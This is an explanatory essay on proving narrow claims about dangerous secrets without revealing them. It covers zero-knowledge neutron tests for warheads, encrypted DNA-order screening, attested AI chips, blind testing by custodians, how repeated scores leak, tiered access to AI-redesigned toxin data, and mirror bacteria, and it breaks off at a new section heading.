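A government that accepts inspection may still have a good reason to keep inspectors away from a weapon. If an inspector learns how a warhead works, both the inspector and the government that sent them now have the dangerous design. Engineers and cryptographers have therefore looked for ways to check a single claim about a secret object, such as that it is a genuine warhead, without learning anything else about it.

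Nuclear treaties have mostly avoided the problem of checking a warhead without seeing its design. American and Soviet (later Russian) agreements limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors could count without looking inside a warhead. The last of these agreements, New START, expired in February 2026. It covered only deployed long-range weapons, so neither side had to account for warheads in storage or for shorter-range ones. If a future treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that the object entering the plant was a real warhead and not a dummy substituted for one hidden elsewhere. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), no state has yet tried to verify this under a treaty with another.

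States have good reasons to keep warhead designs secret. A rival that knew a warhead's explosive power for its weight could better judge the owner's deterrent, and a country without nuclear weapons could use such details to build a bomb sooner. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons, and forbids those countries from accepting such help.

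### Information barriers

An information barrier is an automatic system that takes sensitive measurements of an object but shows the inspector only whether it passed, typically with a green or red light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) compares two ways of determining whether an object passes.

An attribute test checks whether an object has certain agreed properties. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system that checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was at least a minimum mass of it, and whether its mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) was within limits. The host doesn't have to provide a second secret object for comparison. But once the parties agree on the thresholds, the host knows exactly what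 a fake has to contain, and a suitable lump of plutonium could pass even if it had never been part of a weapon.

A template test compares the object with a reference warhead. This makes cheating harder, because the test can distinguish one type of warhead from another and detect that some of the plutonium is missing. But the inspectors need to trust that the reference warhead is genuine, and they cannot open it to check. The usual suggestion is to let them choose a warhead from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies.

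### The UK-Norway exercises

Britain and Norway began working on these problems together in 2007, the first time a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons had done so. They invented a treaty between two fictional countries and acted out the inspections. In June 2009, British inspectors visited a mock dismantling plant in Norway, where the Norwegians played the nuclear-armed hosts. The visit included the first field test of two jointly designed information barriers, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010).

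The countries swapped roles in December 2010, when Norwegians inspected a building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a report by the two countries, describes a frustrating visit. The hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. They gave the inspectors no building plans and would not explain how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on it. The hosts' vague language led to misunderstandings about what the building was for, and fire and explosives rules shortened the visit. When the inspectors left, they still could not identify the routes someone might use to remove material.

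That inspection would have failed even with a perfect detector, because the inspectors needed to know that the object they measured was the one that had arrived and would be the one taken apart. This depended on doors, containers and paperwork. The two governments concluded that hosts and inspectors should settle the procedures well in advance, over several visits if necessary.

Their information barrier measures gamma rays from a sample and reports only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold, which would indicate weapons-grade material. The team tested it in 2012 on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. It worked in the laboratory, but the two governments described it as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

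### Trusting the same device

The host worries that an information barrier will leak measurements, and the inspectors worry that it will show a green light for a dummy. Each side therefore wants to examine the device, but whichever side handles it last could tamper with it. In practice the device would probably stay with the host between inspections.

Designing the device together helps guard against hidden flaws in the plans, but it does not show that a particular copy was built to those plans. Britain and Norway used standard electronic parts. They wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in code much closer to the machine's own instructions, to find out which was easier to check. The chips are harder to check than the software. Kowitt and colleagues write that a modern barrier is likely to contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small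 for X-ray imaging to reveal an unauthorised change. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are bigger.

Joint work can also make people feel surer than they should. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust in the other side from confidence in one's own ability to catch it cheating, and warn that familiarity can lead inspectors to mistake trust for confidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confidence was easily disrupted in an American-British dismantling exercise of 2010 and 2011.

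### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier has to protect a secret that it has already recorded. *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed never recording the secret. It borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers developed in the 1980s. Such a proof is an exchange that convinces someone that a statement is true and teaches them nothing else.

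Their 2012 paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same large secret number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them to check that she has not cheated. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If Bob counts 1,037 marbles in each bucket, the bags held the same number, but he cannot tell how many of the 1,037 came from a bag.

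When the object is a warhead, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and strikes an array of detectors behind it, and fewer get through where the object is thick or dense. The detectors contain droplets of superheated liquid that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay in place, so people can count them afterwards, and the detectors have no electronics to bug.

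In the 2014 method the host does not fill the detectors at random. It fills them with the complement of the image that a genuine warhead would produce, so that the total should come out the same everywhere. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the steps:

1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead, and the host presents the objects that it claims are identical to it.
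2. In private, the host measures how many neutrons pass through such a warhead at various angles and beam energies.
3. Still in private, the host preloads one set of detectors for each object, including the reference. Each detector gets just enough bubbles to bring its expected total up to an agreed number, which is the count the beam would produce with nothing in the way.
4. The inspectors choose an angle and an energy, and the host brings out the matching detectors. The inspectors then decide at random which set goes behind which object.
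5. The host exposes the objects to the beam while each side monitors it with its own instrument.
6. The two sides count the bubbles and apply a statistical test they agreed on beforehand.

The table shows some illustrative counts when the agreed total is 1,200.

| Part of the object | Preload | Count through a genuine warhead | Total | Count through a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 300 | 900 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |
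| Middle | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Core | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,400 |

A genuine warhead gives 1,200 bubbles everywhere. The inspectors knew this number before they arrived, so they learn nothing from it about the warhead's shape or materials. The fake's core lets too many neutrons through, and the inspectors can detect it from the extra 200 bubbles.

The random variation in neutron counts must not reveal anything either. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (a measure of spread) equals the average. The host makes the preload with neutrons, so it varies at random too, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is another Poisson count. The core detector's total therefore typically differs from its average of 1,200 bubbles by about 35, the square root of 1,200, however the bubbles divide between preload and object. If the host could instead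 preload exactly 900 bubbles, only the other 300 would vary, and the total would typically differ from its average by about 17. An inspector who saw many such totals could then work backwards from 17 to 300.

This protection depends on the host following the rules and preparing the detectors accurately. In the example, inspectors can tell from the total of 1,400 that the fake's core lets through 200 more neutrons than the real one. If they later found out what the fake was made of, they could work out something about the real warhead. Cheating therefore puts the host's secrets at risk, which helps to deter it. But an honest host that prepared the wrong preload would leak information in the same way.

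### The odds for a cheat

Suppose the host presents one fake alongside the reference warhead. If it prepares both sets of detectors for a genuine warhead, the fake produces an uneven count. If it instead prepares one set for the genuine warhead and the other for the fake, both counts will be flat only if each set is placed behind its intended object. The inspectors choose which set goes where, so this happens only half the time.

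Random variation also hides some mismatches. If it hides one in ten, the cheat goes undetected in a round with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%. With nine fakes and one reference, the host prepares nine sets for the fakes and one for the reference, and everything matches only if the inspectors put that one set behind the reference. The chance of the cheat going undetected is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. If every round uses new preloads and a new random choice, the chance of it going undetected in all of them is the product of the chances for each round.

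| Rounds | One fake and a reference | Nine fakes and a reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 19% |
| 2 | 30% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.02% |

Glaser and Goldston (2015) give similar figures for a single object, with 50% confidence after one round and 95% after five. A host with nine objects gains nothing by faking only a few. One fake among the nine gives the same 19%. With five fakes, there are 252 ways to divide the two types of detector among the ten objects, and only one of them matches every object.

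More rounds also produce more false alarms. If a genuine warhead fails 1% of tests, testing ten genuine warheads five times each has a 39% chance of producing at least one failure. The parties would need to agree in advance when to repeat a test and when to accuse somebody. Philippe and colleagues left finding the best rule to later work.

### Laboratory results

Philippe and colleagues tried the method at Princeton with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood. One pattern of cubes served as the reference warhead, and they preloaded seven detectors with its complement. They then tested an identical pattern and four altered ones, exposing each of these patterns ten times and adding up the bubbles. The expected total was 1,191 per detector.

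The identical pattern gave a flat count, with no more variation than chance would produce. The test clearly exposed three of the fakes, in which the researchers had swapped the cubes from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. The fourth was harder to detect because it had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and the two metals differ less in how many neutrons they stop (27% for an inch of aluminium, 44% for an inch of steel). Chance alone would produce a result that uneven about 1.3% of the time, so inspectors would probably have wanted another round.

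This demonstrated the principle well, though it used one angle, one beam energy and no nuclear material. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate novel physical technique* (2016) lists the remaining problems, including how to obtain and confirm a reference warhead, how to look after the preloaded detectors so that both sides still trust them, and how to fire neutrons safely at a real weapon.

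Later experiments hid the object's image in another way. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, placed a filter of undisclosed composition in the beam with the object. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so the measurement depends on the object's materials as well as its shape. The inspectors see only the combined effect of object and filter. From this they can calculate an upper limit on what the object contains, but Engel and Danagoulian estimate that a filter with one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make that limit useless to a spy.

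In 2026 Kowitt and colleagues combined such a filter with an information barrier simple enough to check by hand. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary electronic parts and no software or digital chips. Sensitive signals pass through only 15 of the parts. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows, which correspond to particular energies, and ignores the rest.

The team compared highly enriched uranium, as a stand-in for a warhead component, with depleted uranium, as a stand-in for a fake. They divided the count at an energy where uranium-235 absorbs strongly by the count at an energy where neither material does. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted, and the difference was about six times the margin of error. The result comes only from the two days when the neutron source was stable. The researchers have not yet tested plutonium or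 a fake with the right materials in the wrong shape, and they leave the procedure for certifying the parts to future work.

One suggestion is that the inspectors supply several copies of the device and the host take apart all but two. If two of ten copies contain a hidden transmitter, the chance that both are left intact is one in 45. The host should not find this very reassuring, because a spy may need only one working transmitter, and a single altered copy among the ten would have a one-in-five chance of being left intact.

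### Screening DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order and post it to customers. The researchers in Alberta recreated horsepox using DNA they ordered this way. To keep dangerous viruses from people who might misuse them, many companies compare orders with the genomes of known threats before making the DNA. If an order matches, an expert checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

Conventional screening looks for similarities, and harmless organisms share many sequences with dangerous ones, so experts spend a lot of time on false alarms. The MIT Media Lab describes a more serious problem, which is that manufacturers can screen for a newly recognised threat only if it is on their list, but adding it to a public list gives everyone the blueprint and reveals that experts consider it dangerous. Orders may also be confidential, because a drug company does not want competitors to know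 what it is developing.

SecureDNA, a free screening system, aims to check DNA orders against a list of hazards without revealing either to the other side. According to SecureDNA's *Manuscripts*, it looks for exact matches to short stretches found in hazards and not in unrelated genes, and to variants that should work the same way. This reduces false alarms and also suits encryption. A secret key can turn each stretch of DNA into a scrambled code that is always the same for the same stretch, so a computer can compare the codes without access to the DNA sequences.

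Anyone who held that key could scramble any sequence and look it up in the list. SecureDNA therefore divides the key among several parties, using a threshold scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any group of a chosen size can use the key, but a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A straight line starts at a height of 7 and rises by a randomly chosen amount, say 3, with each step. Its height is 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three, and each holder gets one of these points. Any two points fix the line, so two holders could trace it back to 7. One holder alone could not, because lines through a single point can start at any height. (Real systems use remainders after division by a huge prime number, so that a single point gives no hint of the key's size.) To require three holders,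 the system would use a curve that takes three points to fix.

The holders can use the key without assembling it. Suppose the manufacturer wants to check a stretch of DNA that the system represents as 5, and the system scrambles it by multiplying by the key, 7. The code should be 5 × 7 = 35.

1. The manufacturer hides the 5 by multiplying it by a random number, say 4, and sends 20 to two of the holders.
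2. The first holder multiplies 20 by its share, 10, and returns 200. The second multiplies 20 by 13 and returns 260.
3. The manufacturer doubles the first answer and subtracts the second, which gives 140. This is the same calculation that traces the line back to its start (2 × 10 − 13 = 7).
4. It divides 140 by its random number, 4, to get 35, and sends this code to the computer that stores the scrambled list.

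The holders received only 20, which could stand for almost anything, and the computer with the list received only 35. In this toy version, the manufacturer could find the key by dividing 35 by 5. The real system replaces multiplication with an operation that is easy to perform but that no known method can reverse in a practical amount of time.

Requiring more of the holders to take part improves secrecy but reduces reliability. If each of three holders independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.03%, and the chance that all three are corrupt is one in a million. But if each is also offline 1% of the time, requiring all three would stop screening about 3% of the time, compared with 0.03% if two are enough. As with the two-person rule, these figures assume the holders are independent. Three holders that answer to the same government or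 use the same faulty software offer much less protection.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) reviewed SecureDNA's security and did not break its cryptography, but they found weaknesses in the surrounding system, one of which version 1.1.0 fixed.

The people who compile an encrypted list still know what it contains. Encryption also makes their work harder to check, because outsiders can't see whether the list omits an important threat or blocks a harmless sequence that researchers need. A secret list therefore needs reviewers who are allowed to read it and do not answer to its compilers.

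### Chips that can prove what they ran

A laboratory may also want to prove a claim about its computing. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, proposes building a small security processor into the package of a powerful AI chip. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect the processor and the chip, and the device would disable itself if somebody tried to open it.

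The proposal builds on hardware attestation. A processor holds a secret key that never leaves it. The processor records certain facts about what it has done, such as which program it ran, and signs a short statement of them with the key. Outsiders can check the signature with a matching public key, without seeing the data.

Aarne and Petrie give the example of a biology laboratory that uses powerful chips to analyse dangerous data. The laboratory might want to assure outsiders that it is doing conventional analysis and not training a powerful AI model on the data, without revealing what it is studying. The chips could provide proof of this for the computations they run, but the laboratory would also need to stop anyone taking the data elsewhere.

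It is easier to use a chip to verify what it computed than why. Aarne and Petrie note that it would be difficult for a chip even to detect that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. This limits how much chips could help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the legality of an experiment often depends on its purpose.

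The problem of trusting a shared device also returns on a much larger scale. Governments would worry about hidden flaws in each other's designs, just as people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening an encryption standard. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the processor together and justify every choice to one another. Alternatively, each bloc could make its own processor, and every device would contain both and lock down if their outputs disagreed, so that a country could trust the device without trusting the other bloc's processor.

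Production would need monitoring too. They propose thorough tests on a random sample, perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If somebody slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But they say that stealing a powerful AI model might take only one altered device, and the sample would have a 0.1% chance of including it. Protection against that would have to come mainly from the other safeguards, such as guarded factories and random allocation of chips to customers.

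### Objects that nobody declares

All these methods prove a narrow claim about something its owner has put forward. A neutron test can show that nine objects match a reference warhead, but not that the country has only nine. Screening covers only the orders a manufacturer submits, and a signed statement from a chip covers only that chip. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, powerful chips and data centres, but they expect small amounts of computing to escape it. Chemical weapons inspectors had the same difficulty with Russia's Novichoks, which Russia had not declared.

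*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of inspections meant to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though every programme it missed came to light or ended before producing a weapon. Iraq came close to producing one, and governments responded by giving inspectors more power to investigate suspicious sites, often on tips from intelligence agencies. Baker found no known major failures of the strengthened system.

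Those inspectors were mostly looking for plants that make nuclear material, which need equipment, staff and buildings. A finished warhead fits in a small room and can sit there for years, so a state that kept a few in secret would be much harder to catch.

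## Keeping the design away from those who build the defence

Verification can show that a warhead is what its owner claims, but it leaves the warhead with its owner. A more drastic remedy is to stop the same organisation from both building defences and holding weapon designs. Either somebody else keeps the weapon design and tests the defence against it, or the organisation builds defences that can be developed without a weapon design.

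### Testing against a hidden design

In a blind test, the builder sends a finished countermeasure to a custodian. The custodian runs it against the design in private and returns only a score.

The United States tests some gas masks in roughly this way. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) approves the respirators that emergency workers would wear in a chemical attack, and it pays an Army laboratory to test them with real nerve agent, so the manufacturer never needs to own any sarin. The laboratory puts each mask on a mannequin head that can imitate human breathing, according to Edgewood Chemical Biological Center's *Mask-System Agent Testing*.

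Custody works well here because the danger lies in the material. Manufacturers know which agent the laboratory uses and can read about how it behaves. But they all depend on one laboratory, which stopped its sarin tests on 6 October 2022 because of safety problems with a fume hood and a test box. The laboratory did not formally notify the agency for almost three weeks, and it did not expect to have a replacement working until January, according to NIOSH (2022).

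Separating the roles is harder when the danger lies in information. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic described building a filter with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's warheads. The filter was meant to recognise conversations in which somebody might be using a chatbot to help make a nuclear weapon. The agency knew which questions were dangerous but had to keep some of that knowledge classified, and the company had to protect its users' conversations. They therefore tested the filter on artificial prompts they generated from examples the agency supplied.

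FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the filter was tested on more than 300 prompts, that the agency checked its judgements, and that it was 96% accurate. So a builder can make a useful filter from a list of warning signs, without the weapon design. But the test prompts were developed from the agency's own examples, so the score is weak evidence of how the filter handles dangerous questions that the agency did not think of.

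### What the builder loses

A builder can learn from a score that a defence failed, but not why. Suppose a vaccine protects only 60% of animals against a hidden strain. The strain may differ from others in the part of the microbe that the vaccine targets, or the custodian may have let the vaccine get too warm. If the builder doesn't know the cause, they may spend a year redesigning a good vaccine. Under Sion and April's rules for checking software, the verifier reports the input that made a program fail, but a verifier can't do this in a blind test against a weapon, because the input is the secret being kept from the builder.

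A test of DNA screening tools shows why developers may need more detail than a score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compiled a set of dangerous and harmless DNA sequences and sent them without labels to the tools' developers. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, report that every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of the whole set correctly. Most of the remaining disagreements involved a single tool, and some arose because its developer defined a dangerous sequence differently from NIST. A developer who saw only a score would have counted those differences in definition as mistakes.

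This test was only partly blind, because the developers had the sequences but not the labels. NIST has since published both, which helps anyone starting to build a screening tool. But developers can now tune their tools to the labels, so a high score on this set is now weak evidence that a tool works well.

### How repeated scores leak

A test's scores can also reveal its secret answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied competitions in which contestants predict hidden answers and receive a score after each attempt. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions and the score is the exact number of correct answers. A contestant can submit anything, then change one answer at a time. The score goes up or down by one, which reveals the answer to that question. After 101 attempts, the contestant can have every answer without knowing anything about the subject.

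Blum and Hardt describe a method that needs even less thought. The contestant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score better than half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The vote combines the slight advantage each set has over chance. In their experiment, the public score depended on 4,000 of 12,000 hidden answers. By a rough calculation, submitting 1,000 random sets would produce a vote that scores about 61% on those 4,000. It would still score 50% on the other 8,000, because the contestant has learned nothing about them.

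If builders can repeatedly test a defence against the design, the score may overstate how well the defence would work against anything outside the test, and the builders may gradually learn the design. Blum and Hardt proposed a remedy for misleading contest scores that also helps with secrecy. The organiser releases a new score only if an attempt beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If a contestant makes 10,000 attempts instead of 100, the error in ordinary scores can grow about tenfold, but under this method the worst-case limit on the error rises by no more than about a quarter.

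Released scores still leak some information. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) points out that a contestant can exploit them by building on each successful attempt, and proposes adding some randomness to the scores. This also hides small, real improvements from an honest builder, so a custodian has to decide how much progress to give up for secrecy.

Tests on animals or with nerve agent reveal less about the design because they are slow and expensive, so a builder can run fewer of them. Ten pass-or-fail results can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, far too few to reconstruct a genome with millions of letters. But a builder can still learn something valuable from a single result, such as whether a hidden strain resists a particular drug. Software is more of a problem because a builder can run thousands of tests in an afternoon. Drexler's sealed laboratories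 would have let every result out, but a custodian has to limit how many the builder receives.

### The redesigned proteins

Researchers in a recent study of DNA screening both found a weakness and repaired it, then handed control of the sensitive results to somebody else. In late 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that DNA manufacturers' screening systems did not recognise it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger study that followed. The team included people from Microsoft, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). They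 worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

The team kept the weakness secret while it worked on repairs, as software companies often do. Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then tested the fix on variants of 72 proteins. Around July 2024, it told members of an industry group about the weakness and where to get the improved software. The group now has more than 40 member companies and organisations.

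A strict division of duties would probably have taken longer, because the people repairing the software needed to see what it had missed. But the same team also judged how well the repair worked, using computer predictions of which variants were likely to remain harmful. The improved software still missed a small fraction of the variants. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall notes that nobody had tested in a laboratory whether the redesigned proteins behaved like the originals. He thought that such a test would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule it out.

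Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years, much longer than the repair. Some of the experts the team consulted urged full openness, while others wanted to release nothing. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The team then restored much of the missing information and gave the most sensitive material to IBBIS, which would decide who could have it.

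The team sorted this material into three tiers by how much work each would save somebody who wanted to do harm:

- the redesigned protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening systems caught
- the software that produced them.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* sets out the rules for access. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on. IBBIS can release material more widely if the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said in the podcast that rejected applicants would receive the reasons and could challenge them.

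The IBBIS arrangement is better than the usual alternative, in which researchers keep dangerous results to themselves. A few years earlier, another team had used AI to generate 40,000 molecules that might act like nerve agents. It published a warning but not the structures, so other scientists could not check much of the work. Under the IBBIS arrangement, a qualified sceptic can apply for the data and repeat the analysis.

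Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to support the programme permanently, so the custodian does not have to please its funder every year to keep operating.

IBBIS, however, is less independent of the study than of Microsoft. Alexanian co-wrote the study, and IBBIS distributes its own free screening software, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. IBBIS is therefore a dual-role organisation that builds a countermeasure and holds material that could help someone defeat it. If a competitor or a critic of the study applied for the data, IBBIS would have a reason to refuse, though there is no sign that it has ever refused anyone improperly. Letting applicants appeal to somebody outside IBBIS would deal with this with little extra work.

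Other groups are adopting similar rules. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes a consortium founded in 2024 that maintains a common definition of dangerous sequences. Its members have agreed how to share data about weaknesses in screening and, as of 2026, were setting up a permanent group to handle them. The weaknesses that researchers study tend to affect many tools at once, so one discovery may have to reach many developers quickly. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans tiered access for the data and AI tools in its own vaccine development system.

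### The cost of extra holders

Each additional recipient of a design makes a leak more likely. If each holder independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year among n holders is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Who holds the design | Copies | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One builder, or one custodian | 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
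| One builder and a custodian | 2 | 1.0% | 10% |
| Five builders | 5 | 2.5% | 22% |
| Five builders and a custodian | 6 | 3.0% | 26% |

Adding a custodian helps only if it reduces the risk of deliberate misuse by more than it increases the risk of leaks, or if the builder gives up its copy. Suppose each copy of the design has a 0.5% chance of leaking each year, and the builder has a 0.3% chance of misusing it, for a total risk of about 0.8%. If a custodian receives a second copy, the total rises to 1.0% even if the custodian prevents all misuse. If the builder instead hands its only copy to a custodian with no reason to misuse it, the total falls to 0.5%.

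The risk falls most when several builders share a custodian. Five vaccine companies with their own stocks of a dangerous strain have a 2.5% yearly chance of a leak between them. One laboratory that tests all five vaccines has a 0.5% chance. The laboratory may attract more thieves, but even if that doubled its chance of a leak to 1%, it would still be safer than five separate stocks.

Microsoft's account of the IBBIS arrangement does not mention the original team deleting its own copies. If the team kept them, the handover put an independent committee in charge of new access but also added a holder of the material, and each successful applicant adds another. The arrangement may still be worthwhile because it lets researchers check the work and helps developers build better screening. The design tools were also already public, so a capable person could have reproduced some of the material anyway.

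An organisation will also find it hard to prove that it has given up a design. A laboratory can destroy its vials in front of witnesses, although the forgotten smallpox in Maryland shows that it may not know about all of them. Nobody can prove that no copy of a file remains, and the people who studied it will remember some of what they learned. Separate custody is therefore much easier to set up before the builder has seen the design.

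### Defences that need no design

Some defences work without anyone studying a particular weapon. An air filter catches particles according to their size and movement, whether they carry anthrax, influenza or an unidentified microbe. High-efficiency (HEPA) filters catch at least 99.97% of particles about 0.3 micrometres across, which are among the hardest to stop.

Engineers can calculate how much clean air reduces infection without knowing anything about the microbe's genes. In a standard model of airborne infection, a person's chance of catching a disease is 1 − e⁻ᴰ, where D is the dose of infectious particles they breathe in, which is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If an office worker has a 20% chance of catching a disease from a sick colleague, tripling the clean air reduces it to about 7%.

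Clean air alone may not stop an epidemic. Suppose each patient infects three others, half of the infections happen in buildings with improved air, and the improvement prevents two-thirds of those. Each patient then infects two others, and the epidemic still grows. But the tenth round of infection from a single case produces about 1,000 new cases instead of 59,000. The slower spread gives researchers time to make a vaccine, and they can get the microbe from patients without having kept it in advance.

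Protective equipment can also work against a similarly broad range of hazards. AIHA's *Revised NIOSH Handbook Addresses New and Emerging Chemical and Radiological Hazards* (2025) reports that in June 2025, following an assessment with the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense, NIOSH lengthened the list of hazards that one approved class of masks protects against. People who already owned those masks had protection against hazards that were not listed when they bought them. Somebody still had to work out which hazards belonged on the list, but mask manufacturers did not need to hold them all.

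Detection can be broad too. A laboratory can read all the genetic material in a city's waste water and look for any sequence that is becoming more common, whether or not it is on a list of threats. But by the time a sequence shows such a rise, people are already infected, and the rise does not show what the microbe does to them.

DNA manufacturers also check the customer, not just the order, as another defence. An unfamiliar customer with no good explanation for an order is a warning sign whatever the sequence. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told NPR that his company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years, which he took as a sign that misuse is very rare. It could also mean that some malicious customers looked respectable. A trusted insider at a well-known institute, as the US government believes the anthrax mailer was, would easily pass such a check.

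### When a harmless stand-in is enough

Builders can often test broad defences without a dangerous agent, because a stand-in works if it shares the property that the defence acts on. Filters trap particles by size, so harmless spores of the right size are as good as anthrax for testing them. But a mask's canister also traps gases by absorbing them or reacting with them, and a substitute chemical may not react in the same way. NIOSH therefore requires tests with real agents before it approves a mask.

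Vaccines and antidotes are more demanding, because the immune system recognises fine details of a microbe, and an antidote has to act on the poison itself or undo its particular effects. Some doubt remains about whether a product works if it hasn't been tested against the real threat, as is the case with the smallpox drug tecovirimat.

DNA screening also depends on a list of known threats, even when the list is encrypted. Wittmann expects a harder problem as AI tools begin to design proteins that resemble nothing in nature. Screeners would then have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does, which biologists often cannot do. No custodian could help, because there would be no known design to compare the protein with. Wittmann thinks DNA screening should be one of several lines of defence.

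### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the hardest case for the proposal to avoid a dangerous design altogether. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, so they might not detect it, and viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it.

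In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could seriously endanger people, animals, plants and the environment. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) says that the ability to make them was at least a decade away, though early work had begun. The group recommended against research aimed at creating them unless evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. One member, Kate Adamala, had herself worked towards making mirror cells.

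As reported, the recommendation makes no exception for defensive work, so it would also rule out building the bacteria to study how to fight them. American and British officials reached the opposite conclusion in 1942. Under the earlier test, holding a design is justified only if q × d > x × (1 − d). While nobody can make a mirror bacterium, q, the yearly chance that an adversary uses one, is close to zero. Suppose q is 0.01% and working with the real organism would avert half the damage from an attack (d = 0.5). Building it would then pass the test only if it added less than 0.01% a year to the chance of an escape or misuse (x), or one such event in 10,000 years, which no laboratory could credibly promise. Success would also show others how to do it, which would raise q.

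The case for building mirror organisms would be stronger if somebody else were about to succeed. Adamala says that the remaining steps need no scientific breakthrough and that she could list them. In a Think Global Health commentary, signatories of a later appeal against creating mirror life argue that once the technology exists, it is hard to imagine how anyone could stop a determined attacker. Kurzweil used much the same premise to argue that defenders would need self-replicating machines of their own. The signatories conclude instead that nobody should develop the technology, and that governments need lasting policies because scientists' self-restraint will not be enough. Their conclusion is better than Kurzweil's while the ability is years away and few groups are capable of pursuing it. The American funding ban of July 2026 covers the creation of mirror organisms, but only in federally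 funded work.

Defenders can do a lot in the meantime. Chemists can make individual mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce, and test whether immune cells respond to them. Researchers can look for drugs that work equally well on ordinary and mirror-image life, and a filter will catch a mirror bacterium as readily as an ordinary one of the same size. These experiments cannot show how a whole mirror bacterium would grow in an animal or in soil, or whether a treatment would cure an infection. If somebody built one, defenders would have to start that work after the threat had appeared.

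## Software attacks held by those who defend software

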